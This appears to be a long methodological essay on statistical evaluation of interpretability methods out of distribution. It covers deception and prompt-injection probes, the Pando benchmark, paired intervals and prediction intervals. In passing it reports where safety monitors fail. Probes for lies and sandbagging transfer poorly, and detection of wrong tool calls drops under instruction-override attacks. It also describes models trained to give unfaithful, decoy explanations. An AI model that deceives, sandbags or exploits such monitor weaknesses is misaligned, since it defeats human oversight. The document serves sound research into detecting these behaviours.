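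Labels can also be misleading. Researchers often produce lies by telling a model to lie, and a probe can then detect the instruction instead of the lie. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), the model had answered correctly in 29 to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive. Probes detected these correct answers just as reliably as the actual lies, with an AUC of at least 0.998 for both. Testing on a new dataset wouldn't reveal this problem if it used the same kind of instruction.

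Bhandari and Lingthep trained probes on agents' normal runs and tested them under attack. For one model, Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUC for spotting wrong tool calls fell from 0.695 to 0.431 when the attack overrode the system's instructions. The AUC of a simple measure of the model's uncertainty rose from 0.736 to 0.758, so its lead over the probe grew from 0.04 to 0.33.

More access to a model's internals may not help with unfamiliar behaviour. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors on four large language models and varied how many layers the detector could read (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). Reading more layers did not always help with types of lie missing from the training data, though larger detectors still did better.

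### New models

Interpretability researchers usually train a new probe for each language model, so a test on new models shows whether the method transfers, not whether a particular probe does. Fomin's results varied a lot between models. With the InjecAgent dataset held out, probing caught 98.9% of its attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

The ranking of methods also changed between models. A probe on the raw activations beat an SAE probe in held-out accuracy by 7.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B and by about two points on Llama-3.3-70B, but the SAE probe was 7.9 points better on Gemma-3-27B. Testing only the Llama models would have shown a consistent advantage for raw activations. Three models from two families are too few to tell which result is typical.

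The largest of the 17 held-out datasets also accounts for 5.3 points of the 7.3-point gap. The SAE probe did very badly on that dataset, but it was more accurate on nine of the 17.

### Fixed thresholds and AUC

Suppose a probe scores the attacks in a new dataset between 0.3 and 0.4, and the harmless prompts between 0.1 and 0.2. Its AUC is 1 because every attack scores higher than every harmless prompt, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it misses every attack.

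David and colleagues argue for the fixed threshold because it reflects how a probe works when deployed without labelled data from the new setting. Choosing a new threshold for each dataset would test that adjustment as well as the probe. AUC suits researchers who want to know whether the activations contain the information at all, or who will have some labelled data to reset the threshold.

The choice can decide which method wins. The table shows results for David and colleagues' five probes with whole datasets held out. Mean AUC is the average of the AUCs from ranking prompts within each of the seven mixed datasets, while pooled AUC comes from ranking the prompts from all seven together.

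| Probe | Mean AUC | Pooled AUC | Accuracy at 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, end of message | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0 |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8 |
| Attention | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0 |
| MultiMax | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1 |

The best method differs between columns. The attention probe ranks prompts best within a dataset, but its scores are less comparable across datasets. The pooled ranking is also harder to interpret because it mixes scores from seven separately trained probes, one for each held-out dataset.

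A high AUC can also hide poor detection at the low false-alarm rates a monitor has to run at. The typing errors described earlier lowered the linear probe's AUC by only half a point, but they lowered the share of attacks it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 12 points. New datasets are a larger problem. Even with the threshold reset to give 1% false alarms on each of the seven held-out datasets, the linear probe caught an average of only 39% of attacks.

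Results at a single fixed threshold can't show whether a probe failed because it separates the classes poorly or because the threshold was badly placed. In the Gemini study, the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks but raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. A lower threshold for long prompts might have caught many of the missed attacks, but the published error rates don't show how many. Similarly, the SAE probe beat the other probe on Gemma-3-27B in accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. Without the AUC of both probes, the difference could be due to a badly placed threshold for the other probe.

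### Whether tuning may use out-of-distribution data

Researchers who have OOD data can be tempted to use some of it to choose a layer, threshold or design. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared three ways to choose settings for image classifiers meant to work on unfamiliar kinds of images: using spare data from the training sources, leaving out one training source at a time, or using data from the test source itself. The last option assumes knowledge that a real user may lack. With all three, none of the specialised methods tested beat ordinary training by more than one point on average over seven image collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

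Fomin later found a similar result for prompts. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight or removing the directions that identify a dataset, changed held-out accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points, far too little to close the gap.

The choice of layer and token position can affect accuracy more than the choice of classifier. Across seven combinations of layer and token position on Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's held-out accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%, while logistic regression beat a small neural network by only 1.7 points. For the other models, Fomin picked the layer with the best held-out accuracy, so those scores are probably a little too high. Ying and colleagues chose their layer by how well probes transferred between the five types of statement, so those transfer scores come from data that guided the design. The failure on sycophantic lies was measured on data that played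 no part in that choice.

Under the strict rule for test sets, OOD data used to make a choice become development data, so the final test needs another OOD set. With many datasets, researchers can nest the procedure: they set one dataset aside, choose the settings by leaving out each of the others in turn, and score only the chosen settings on the dataset they set aside. They then repeat this for every dataset. With 29 datasets and five candidate layers, choosing the settings requires training 4,060 probes. This is practical for logistic regression, which takes minutes per fit, but not for methods that require finetuning a language model.

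Kramár and colleagues relaxed the rule in one place. They tested a system that passes a prompt to a language model when the probe is unsure, and plotted its error on test data as they varied the thresholds for doing so. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter. The selection effect is probably small, but the lowest point on such a curve still slightly underestimates the true error.

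A probe trained directly on the test distribution is a legitimate ceiling, as long as nobody presents its result as transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used such a probe to judge a method for choosing directions in a model's activations. A language model looked at the highest- and lowest-scoring examples along each direction and picked the directions that seemed to be about deception in general. The method closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the ceiling on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

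### Whether in-distribution accuracy predicts transfer

OOD tests would matter less if the method that scored best on familiar data also scored best on new data. *Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that this is often true of image classifiers. When many models' accuracy on new data was plotted against their accuracy on the original data, the points fell close to a straight line, including for satellite and wildlife photographs. The new ImageNet test set built by Recht and colleagues fits this pattern, since it barely changed the ranking of models.

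The relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data has exceptions. John Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial image distortions and for tissue slides. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data. It suggests that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of which models they compared.

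Even a strong correlation is little help in judging small gains. The classifiers in these studies differed in accuracy by tens of percentage points, so a line can fit them very well even if individual models lie a point or two above or below it. That scatter is as large as the gap between RelP and the coding agent's final variant in Pando.

For probes, scores on familiar data are often too close to the maximum to predict performance on new datasets. In Fomin's cross-validation, the AUCs for the four main language models were between 0.996 and 0.999. When whole datasets were held out, they ranged from 0.829 to 0.920, and the model with the lowest cross-validation score had the second-highest AUC.

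Ying and colleagues found a measure that predicts how well a probe transfers to a new dataset much better than accuracy does. It measures how closely the probe aligns with one trained on the new dataset, giving more weight to directions in which the new dataset's activations vary most. This similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer. But calculating it requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can test the original probe on them directly.

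## Measuring whether a gain transfers

When researchers say that a gain "transfers" to out-of-distribution (OOD) data, they may mean that the new method still scores well, that it still beats the older one, or that its lead is as large as before. These are different claims. If the new method falls from 90% to 70% on OOD data while the older one falls from 85% to 60%, the new method's score drops by 20 points, but its lead grows from 5 points to 10.

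### An estimate and an interval for each claim

Let D_in be the mean paired difference between two methods on familiar data, and D_out the same difference on new data. A method's OOD score needs an ordinary confidence interval, and its OOD lead, D_out, needs a paired one. To find out whether the lead has changed, researchers have to estimate the drop, D_in − D_out. If the familiar and new sets contain different models, the standard error of the drop is √(SE_in² + SE_out²). If both sets contain the same items, as when researchers add typing errors to prompts they have already used, they should calculate the drop for each item and average the results.

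The coding agent in Pando developed its final variant on car-buying models without explanations, and Zhong and colleagues then compared it with RelP on film and policy models. The variant led by 2.0 points on cars (82.7% against 80.7%) and by 1.4 points on the other two scenarios (80.6% against 79.2%). The last two intervals in the table are calculated from the published figures, assuming a correlation of 0.9 between the two methods' scores across models.

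| Claim about film and policy models | Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variant still scores well | its accuracy | 80.6% | 78.1% to 83.1% |
| It still beats RelP | its lead on these models | 1.4 points | 0.3 to 2.5 |
| Its advantage is as large as before | lead on cars minus lead on these models | 0.6 points | −1.3 to +2.5 |

The score alone is weak evidence of transfer, because even the black-box baseline does about as well on film and policy models (75.2%) as on cars (74.4%).

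The evidence that the variant beats RelP is about as strong on the new scenarios as it was on cars. In both cases, the interval excludes zero only if r, the correlation between the two methods' scores, is above about 0.84. The variant's 5.4-point lead over the black-box baseline on the new scenarios is significant even if their scores are uncorrelated, but an unknown part of that lead comes from the variant's rewritten prompt.

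Pando's data show neither full transfer nor a loss. The interval for the drop runs from −1.3 points, which would mean the gain grew, to 2.5 points, which is more than the original gain. A claim of full transfer would need an equivalence test. With a margin of one point, for example, the upper end of the interval would have to be below 1.

Measuring a drop in a gain between familiar and new models takes much more data than measuring the gain itself. The noise in the two gains adds up, which doubles the variance when the two sets are the same size. A drop of half the gain is also a smaller effect to detect, which multiplies the required number of models by four. At r = 0.9, detecting a two-point gain with 80% power takes about 120 models, but detecting the loss of half of it takes about 940 familiar models and 940 new ones.

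### Why the ratio of two gains is unstable

These results don't give a precise estimate of how much of the gain transferred, because the interval for the gain on cars runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points. The measured gains, 2.0 points on cars and 1.4 elsewhere, give a share of 70%. But if the true gain on cars were 0.4, a gain of 1.4 elsewhere would be 350% of it, and if it were 3.6, only 39%.

A standard way to calculate an interval for the ratio, Fieller's method, keeps every value q that satisfies

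|D_out − q · D_in| ≤ √(h_out² + q² · h_in²),

where h_in and h_out are the half-widths of the intervals for the two gains. In other words, it keeps every q for which the data don't rule out that the new gain is q times the old one. For the variant's accuracy at r = 0.9, the result is 13% to about 390%. At r = 0.8, the gain on cars is no longer distinguishable from zero, and the interval for the ratio has no upper limit.

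The ratio of the new gain to the original gain is unreliable when the original gain could be zero. A small change in the original gain can then change the ratio enormously or reverse its sign, while the difference between the gains stays stable. Ratios are more informative when the original gain is several standard errors from zero. For field F1, the variant's gain fell from 4.9 points on cars to 3.0 on the other scenarios, a ratio of 61% with an interval of 28% to 125% at r = 0.9.

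### Field F1 and the unfaithful setup

Zhong and colleagues also tested the variant on the 240 models that give false explanations. The table shows its gains over RelP in points, with 90% intervals calculated at r = 0.9.

| Test models | Accuracy gain | Field F1 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, no explanation (80 models) | 2.0 ± 1.6 | 4.9 ± 2.2 |
| Films and policy, no explanation (160) | 1.4 ± 1.1 | 3.0 ± 1.5 |
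| All three scenarios, unfaithful (240) | 0.8 ± 0.9 | 1.9 ± 1.4 |

Every gain is positive, and under this assumption the intervals for the field F1 gains all exclude zero. Both measures also decline down the table. The clearest decline is the three-point drop in field F1 from cars to the unfaithful models (interval 0.4 to 5.6), but at r = 0.8 its interval also includes zero.

The gain may be smaller on unfaithful models because the variant uses the model's own explanations. It gives GPT-5.1 both RelP's scores and the model's words after "yes, because" or "no, because", with instructions to use this reasoning when choosing thresholds. In the unfaithful setup, those words describe a decoy rule. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 only the model's words, it named decoy fields 21.8% of the time, against 15.2% expected by chance. RelP's scores caused no significant bias toward decoy fields.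 The agent developed the variant on models with no training in explaining themselves, so it had little reason to guard against false explanations.

Selection could also explain a decline. As calculated earlier, choosing the best of 78 variants could have inflated the gain on cars by 0.7 to 1.7 points if the final comparison reused all the search models. The gain could then fall by 0.6 points even if the change of scenario had no effect. Separating the two effects requires a third group, cars that the search never used. The drop from the search models to those cars measures the effect of selection, and any further drop from those cars to films measures the effect of the new scenario.

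The OOD scores should be largely free of selection, because the agent didn't use the other scenarios' models during development. Zhong and colleagues checked those scenarios after each improvement, but none of the 22 human messages the agent received directed it towards any of its nine main improvements.

Gains can also vary between scenarios when nobody has run a search. RelP beats the plain gradient method by 3.9 points on cars but by only 0.8 on the other two scenarios. At r = 0.8, the 3.1-point drop has an interval of 0.2 to 6.0. RelP is older than Pando, so tuning on car models probably didn't cause the drop.

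### How far Pando's tests reach

Pando's film and policy models differ from its car models in subject, field names and wording. They share almost everything else, including the ten-field layout, the tree-shaped rules and the base model. The unfaithful set changes the models' descriptions of themselves, but a third of its models are about car buying.

Parts of the variant suit Pando's design. The variant's one-field candidate rules help whenever the true rule is made of thresholds on single fields, whether the subject is cars or films. They might help much less with a rule that adds up weighted scores for price, age and fuel economy, and no OOD test includes such a rule. Zhong and colleagues themselves warn that real models may depend on features that are hidden or only indirectly expressed in the input.

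The last change in the agent's search shows how a narrow development set can hide a fault. One of Pando's text formats, a plain list of fields and values, includes a header, which the variant treated as an extra field. The 40 car models used for development received ordinary sentences without a header, so fixing the bug did not change the development score. Testing on new subjects in the same sentence format would not have revealed the bug either.

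### Scenarios as the unit of analysis

The 160 film and policy models give a fairly precise estimate of the average gain in those two scenarios. They say much less about a new scenario, such as approving loans, because the gain may vary from one scenario to another. Suppose the true gains vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of τ. With k scenarios and n models in each, the variance of the average gain as an estimate for scenarios in general is

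τ²/k + s²/(kn),

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences between models in the same scenario. Training more models shrinks only the second term.

If τ is one point and s is 8.7, its value on cars at r = 0.9, two scenarios with 80 models each give a standard error of 1.0. Training 8,000 models in each scenario would lower it only to 0.7. Spreading the original 160 models over 20 scenarios, with eight in each, would also lower it to 0.7.

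To make a claim about new scenarios, an analyst can average the gain within each scenario and treat those averages as the data. The t multiplier for a 90% interval is then 6.31 with two scenarios and 1.83 with ten. RelP leads the black-box baseline by 3.4 points on films and 4.6 on policy, an average of 4.0. The 90% interval for that average is 2.3 to 5.7 points with models as the unit and r = 0.8, but 0.2 to 7.8 with the two scenarios as the unit.

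Even that wide interval is unreliable, because two numbers can be close by chance. RelP leads the gradient method by 0.7 points on films and 0.9 on policy, which gives an interval of only 0.2 to 1.4 points. But each of these leads has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the lead on cars was 3.9 points.

The same applies to probes tested on whole datasets. In the study by David and colleagues, a claim about new datasets is based on 29 observations for accuracy and seven for within-dataset AUC, however many prompts the datasets contain.

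### Random-effects averages and prediction intervals

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine trials from different hospitals, and they often use a random-effects meta-analysis. For benchmark scenarios, it treats the observed gain in scenario j as

g_j = μ + u_j + e_j,

where μ is the average gain over all scenarios of this kind, u_j is the amount by which this scenario's true gain differs from μ, and e_j is sampling error from having a limited number of models.

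In eight invented scenarios with 80 models each, one method's gains over another are 3.5, 0.5, 2.5, −0.5, 4.0, 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5 points, each with a standard error of 1.0.

1. The average gain is 2.0 points.
2. The variance of the eight gains is 2.36. Sampling error accounts for 1.0² = 1.0 of this, so the estimate of τ² is 1.36, and τ is about 1.2 points.
3. The standard error of the average is √(2.36/8), or 0.54. The multiplier for eight scenarios is 1.89, so the 90% confidence interval for μ is 1.0 to 3.0.

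When the scenarios have different standard errors, the analyst weights each gain by 1/(SE_j² + τ²), so precise estimates count for more. If τ is large compared with the standard errors, the weights become nearly equal, because a precise estimate for one scenario is then little help in estimating the gains in the others.

The confidence interval in step 3 is for the average gain. As *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* explains, such an interval measures how precisely researchers know the mean and says nothing about how much the effects vary. Someone who plans to use the method in one new scenario needs a prediction interval, which is a range for the true gain in that scenario. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter introduced the usual version in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009):

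μ̂ ± t · √(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²),

where μ̂ and τ̂ are the estimates of μ and τ, and t has k − 2 degrees of freedom. In the example, t is 1.94 and the 90% prediction interval is 2.0 ± 2.5, or −0.5 to 4.5. The method clearly helps on average, but it could still do harm in the next scenario.

The next table shows how larger studies would change the two intervals if the estimates of μ and τ stayed the same.

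| Design | 90% confidence interval for the average gain | 90% prediction interval for a new scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 8 scenarios, 80 models each | 1.0 to 3.0 | −0.5 to 4.5 |
| 8 scenarios, 800 models each | 1.2 to 2.8 | −0.4 to 4.4 |
| 20 scenarios, 80 models each | 1.4 to 2.6 | −0.1 to 4.1 |

More data cannot narrow the prediction interval much below ±1.9 points, because the remaining width is real variation between scenarios. *Beyond prediction intervals* therefore proposes also reporting the share of comparable studies in which the effect would be large enough to matter, and the share in which it would be harmful. In the invented example, under the same t distribution, a new scenario has about a 77% chance of a gain above one point and about a 9% chance of a loss.

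These intervals are only approximate when there are few scenarios. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the k − 2 as an ad hoc allowance for not knowing τ, and notes that the formula assumes normally distributed effects. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies. They report that the usual formula's average coverage is too low when there are few studies, while a bootstrap version has the correct average coverage with as few as three.

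Even when simulated 95% prediction intervals had the right coverage on average, most of those based on few studies covered nearly all the true effects, while some covered much less than 95% of them. A reader therefore can't assume that one published interval contains 95% of future effects.

With two scenarios, the formula has zero degrees of freedom and gives no interval. Pando has three scenarios, which leaves one degree of freedom. RelP leads the black-box baseline by 6.2 points on cars, 3.4 on films and 4.6 on policy. At r = 0.8, sampling error is enough to explain the variation in these leads, so the estimate of τ is zero. The prediction interval still runs from −0.7 to 10.1, because the multiplier for one degree of freedom is 6.31. Mátrai and colleagues also warn that an estimate of zero is probably too low, since there is almost always some variation between settings.

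### Whether chosen scenarios count as a sample

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticised language experiments that tested people on a small set of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. The experimenters treated the people, but not the words, as a random sample. Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis* (2022), extends the criticism to tasks and research sites, and argues that ignoring how results vary across them can greatly increase the rate of false positives. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* gives the usual remedy, which is to treat the stimuli as a random sample of those the researchers could have used.

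Prediction intervals fit benchmarks awkwardly because researchers choose scenarios such as cars, films and policy violations deliberately, often for convenience or variety, rather than drawing them at random from all decision settings. The variation among three chosen scenarios may therefore be a poor guide to the variation among the settings an auditor will meet, and a prediction interval could look more rigorous than it is. Higgins and colleagues limit their predictions to new studies that are "sufficiently similar" to the old ones. A model that reads free-text medical notes would hardly be similar enough to Pando's models.

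However, an analyst who treats the scenarios as fixed can claim only that the variant beat RelP on film and policy models, not that it beats RelP on new scenarios. Yarkoni's main demand, that the wording of a conclusion match what the statistics estimate, applies however researchers chose the scenarios. In reply, Braver and Braver (2022) accept Yarkoni's concern but reject his pessimism. They argue that researchers can extend their claims step by step and combine results through meta-analysis.

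Choosing scenarios deliberately can even be an advantage if researchers pick ones that are likely to break the method. Knowing how a method works also helps to predict whether a gain will transfer. Zhong and colleagues measured what explained the variation in each method's scores on five two-valued fields in the car models. For RelP, the identity of the field explained 3% of the variation, and whether the rule used that field explained a further 56%. For the logit lens, the figures were 47% and 2%. RelP's scores therefore depend very little on which field they describe, which is a reason to expect them to work with other field names. This argument doesn't depend on sampling scenarios, but it is only as good as the evidence about the mechanism.

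With two or three scenarios, the most informative choice is to report the gain in each and limit the claim to those scenarios. A random-effects analysis becomes useful at around ten scenarios, if they resemble the settings where people will use the method.

The right analysis also depends on the study design. In brain-imaging studies, every participant usually sees every stimulus. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* explains that running separate analyses across participants and across stimuli doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate, so researchers need a single statistical model with random effects for both. Each Pando model belongs to only one scenario, so averaging within scenarios is enough. If researchers tested the same Pando models in several text formats and wanted to generalise to new formats, they would need a single analysis with random effects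 for both the Pando models and the formats.

### When a lower score doesn't mean a worse method

A method can score lower on new data because those data contain less for it to find. Garg showed this with small transformers trained to estimate the average effect in a random-effects meta-analysis. Each transformer saw the results of several simulated studies and each study's sampling variance σ_i², but not the between-study variance τ². To weight the studies correctly, it had to infer τ² from how much the results varied.

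Garg then trained probes to predict the logarithm of the total precision, Σ 1/(σ_i² + τ²), from the transformer's activations. On familiar data, most of the variation came from real differences between studies. On the shifted data, the median share due to sampling error rose from 31% to 71%. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like a failure to transfer.

Because the data were simulated, Garg could calculate the exact floor (the best prediction from the sampling variances alone) and the exact ceiling (the best prediction from the transformer's full input).

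| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The ceiling fell because noisy studies contain little information about τ², which limits what any probe can recover. The probe recovered about the same share of the available information.

Comparing gains would have been misleading in the same way. In a separate analysis with linear predictors, adding the activations to the sampling variances raised R² by 0.58 on familiar data and by 0.31 on shifted data, a drop of almost half. But the largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the activations supplied about 95% of it both times.

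The transformers' own predictions did get worse, with squared error 12 to 15 times as large on the shifted data. Much of this increase was unavoidable, since even an ideal estimator that knew τ² would have had roughly five to seven times its original error, judging by the published ratios. But the transformers' error also grew relative to the ideal estimator's, from within 3% of it to between 2.1 and 2.6 times as large. A probe can therefore keep working on new data while the model it reads makes poorer use of the same information.

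Little in Pando suggests that the variant's gains are smaller because less information is available. The tree vote, which uses only the ten labelled examples, scores 76.2% on cars and averages 77.6% on films and policy, so the examples seem to reveal at least as much in the new scenarios. The variant closes 10% of the gap between RelP's score and 100% on cars, 7% on the other scenarios and 4% in the unfaithful setup, so its gains shrink even relative to the room for improvement.

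The best score attainable from ten examples is below 100%, and nobody has calculated this ceiling for each scenario. If researchers underestimate the ceiling on new data, the share of headroom recovered looks too high, which could hide a real loss of transfer.

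## Reporting the comparison

Several calculations so far assume a value for the correlation r, or treat two scenarios as one, because the necessary figures were never published. Pando is better documented than most benchmarks, so readers of other benchmarks will usually have even less information.

### What papers report now

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They selected the papers from six conferences on machine learning and language processing held between 2018 and 2024, using a keyword search, screening by a language model and manual review. Only 16.0% of the papers used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results.

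The 16% includes papers that only printed error bars, so the share that tested a difference may be lower. People often quote it as the share that ran statistical tests, and Bean and colleagues do so themselves later in the paper. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. On 46 papers that two people coded, agreement averaged 0.52 over 30 questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. There is no separate agreement figure for the statistics question, so 16% is approximate, though many papers would have to be miscoded for the true share to be over half.

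Papers that report error bars may still leave out data noise. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as a worked example and count its standard deviations over multiple runs as a strength, but these capture only prediction noise.

No comparable count seems to exist for interpretability papers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has no standardised system for auditing experiments. Papers vary widely in how they report uncertainty. MIB reports no intervals for its main scores, while Pando reports one for every score in its main results. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over three training seeds. With three seeds, a 90% interval for the mean extends 1.7 standard deviations on either side, so a reader who treats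 the standard deviation as an interval will be overconfident. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) states that all its error bars are much smaller than the effects and that all the effects are significant. That may well be true, but the statement doesn't specify which sources of variation the bars include.

### What conferences ask for

Both statements are answers to a checklist that authors must attach to every submission to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 2021 checklist had one item on statistics, about whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds. Under the current version, reprinted in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), authors should name the sources of variation that their error bars capture, explain the calculation and its assumptions, state whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors, and avoid bars that extend to impossible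 values.

Following these instructions would have made clear what the ±0.5% in Pando means. But they don't mention paired differences or the number of variants tried, so a paper can follow all of them and still leave readers unable to tell whether one method beats another. Authors may also answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the compute that error bars would require.

Authors should also say whether an interval is for accuracy on the benchmark itself or on the wider population, a distinction that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes in its guidance.

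### A table for a paired comparison

The table below lists what a reader needs to judge a claim that one method beats another. It uses figures from Zhong and colleagues to compare the coding agent's final variant with RelP. The differences and the thresholds for r are calculated from their separate 90% intervals, and "missing" marks figures they don't report.

| | Cars | Films | Policy | Films and policy together | All three, unfaithful setup |
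|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final variant, accuracy (%) | 82.7 ± 3.3 | missing | missing | 80.6 ± 2.5 | 79.5 ± 2.1 |
| RelP, accuracy (%) | 80.7 ± 3.7 | 77.0 ± 3.7 | 81.4 ± 3.4 | 79.2 ± 2.5 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
| Difference (points) | 2.0 | missing | missing | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Paired interval for the difference | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Correlation r between the two methods | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |
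| Interval excludes zero if r exceeds | 0.84 | unknown | unknown | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Difference in field F1 (points) | 4.9 | missing | missing | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| F1 interval excludes zero if r exceeds | 0.30 | unknown | unknown | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Units: finetuned models | about 80 | about 80 | about 80 | about 160 | about 240 |
| Runs of each method per model | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |
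| Models also used to choose among the 78 variants | missing (at most 40) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four columns are for models that give no explanation. The missing film and policy scores matter because an average gain of 1.4 points could be 1.4 points in each scenario, or 2.8 in one and none in the other. Only the first case would support a claim that the gain transfers to both.

For a benchmark of right-or-wrong items, authors can replace r with the number of items that only the first method got right and the number that only the second got right. Readers can then run McNemar's test themselves. For Pando, a row for the black-box baseline with the final variant's rewritten prompt would also help.

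### What the figures allow Zhong and colleagues to claim

Zhong and colleagues describe the variant's accuracy gains as modest and mostly within the overlap of the confidence intervals, and say that the improvements transfer to out-of-distribution scenarios. The version below is limited to what the published figures support.

On about 80 car-buying models, the best of 78 variants scored 2.0 points higher than RelP in accuracy and 4.9 points higher in field F1. On about 160 film and policy models that were not used to choose the variant, it scored 1.4 points higher in accuracy and 3.0 points higher in field F1. Without paired intervals, these figures do not establish whether the accuracy gains differ from zero, or whether the gain in accuracy or field F1 is smaller outside car buying.

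This wording leaves out "modest" because whether a gain is modest depends on how large a gain would matter, and Zhong and colleagues don't set a threshold. It leaves out the overlap between the intervals because they would almost certainly have overlapped even if the gain were real. It reports the two gains instead of "transfer" so that readers can see that the lead stayed positive without inferring that it stayed the same size. If someone calculates the paired intervals, those can replace the last sentence.

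### The smaller gap on Pando's website

The final variant leads RelP by only 0.6 points on the project's website, compared with 1.6 points in the paper. The website seems to count the ten examples shown to GPT-5.1 as correct predictions.

In that case, a method with a held-out accuracy of x% would score 0.9x + 10 on the website.

| Method | Paper (%) | 0.9 × paper + 10 | Website (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
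| Black-box baseline | 75.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Final variant | 81.3 | 83.2 | 82.3 |

The formula also works for the other methods on the website, to within rounding. The website's figures may come from the cached results that Zhong and colleagues released, which still include the examples that the method saw. The analysis scripts remove those examples.

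This doesn't explain why the final variant's score is 82.3, which is 0.9 points lower than the formula predicts. The paper, website and repository don't give a reason. The website could show a different run or an earlier version of the variant. The score could also be a typo for 83.2, with the last two digits swapped, but that is a guess.

The discrepancy is large enough to affect the conclusion. Combining all three scenarios, the paper's 1.6-point gain is distinguishable from zero if r exceeds about 0.7. The website's gap is equivalent to about 0.7 points of held-out accuracy, and r would have to exceed about 0.95. (Both thresholds assume the paper's interval widths, and neither allows for selection on the car models.)

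### Why individual predictions matter

If the final variant's predictions were available, anyone could recalculate its score to settle the question and fill in most of the missing cells in the table above. The released files also include the rule that GPT-5.1 wrote for each model, for the methods they cover.

Individual results can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for when the paper came out. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from bAbI Task 15, a test of simple deduction. In a typical question, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model has to answer what Emily is afraid of. The analysis grouped about 1,000 questions by which models got them right, and questions in the same group mostly had the same correct answer. In one group every answer was "sheep", and in another nearly all were "wolf". Models'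 scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name. A new model could gain a few points just by answering "wolf" more often, and the average score would not show that this was the reason.

One of two common objections to releasing this data is that test questions could end up in the training data of future models. The paper suggests keeping some items private, restricting access or delaying the release. Such leakage is less of a concern for Pando, because researchers can train new models on newly drawn rules.

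The other objection is the extra work. The model's responses already exist by the time a paper is written, so the work is mostly converting the files to a standard format, checking them and uploading them. The paper's own archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models in one format, so this is feasible on a large scale. But maintaining a shared archive takes continuing effort and funding.

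### How much to ask of exploratory work

Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, objects to the NeurIPS statistics requirements altogether. Recht, who is also the first author of the study that rebuilt the ImageNet test set, notes that the checklist has doubled in length since 2021, to 3,800 words, and argues that nobody has explained how its statistical rules improve papers. He thinks the big advances of the past 15 years came from researchers following their sense of what would work. For a test with only 15 questions, he recommends just looking at the answers.

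That is good advice when the claim is that a model can do something at all, since one solved problem may be enough to prove it. It doesn't help when the claim is that one method is two points better on average, because nobody could confirm that by reading thousands of predictions. But Recht's complaint about box-ticking is fair, since an author can answer the checklist's question with one sentence about significance and the reader learns very little.

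In *metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht calls for stronger norms about openness in code, data and models. This would help a lot, because anyone with the individual predictions can calculate a paired interval. But readers can't tell from the finished methods' predictions how many other variants the authors tried, unless the authors also release a log of the search.

Fuller reporting could be a burden if it applied to every experiment. Pando's coding agent tested most of its 78 variants on 40 models or fewer. Testing all of them on the 120 models needed to detect a two-point gain (at r = 0.9) would have taken at least three times as much compute, mostly for variants that the agent discarded. Reporting requirements make more sense if they depend on what a paper claims.

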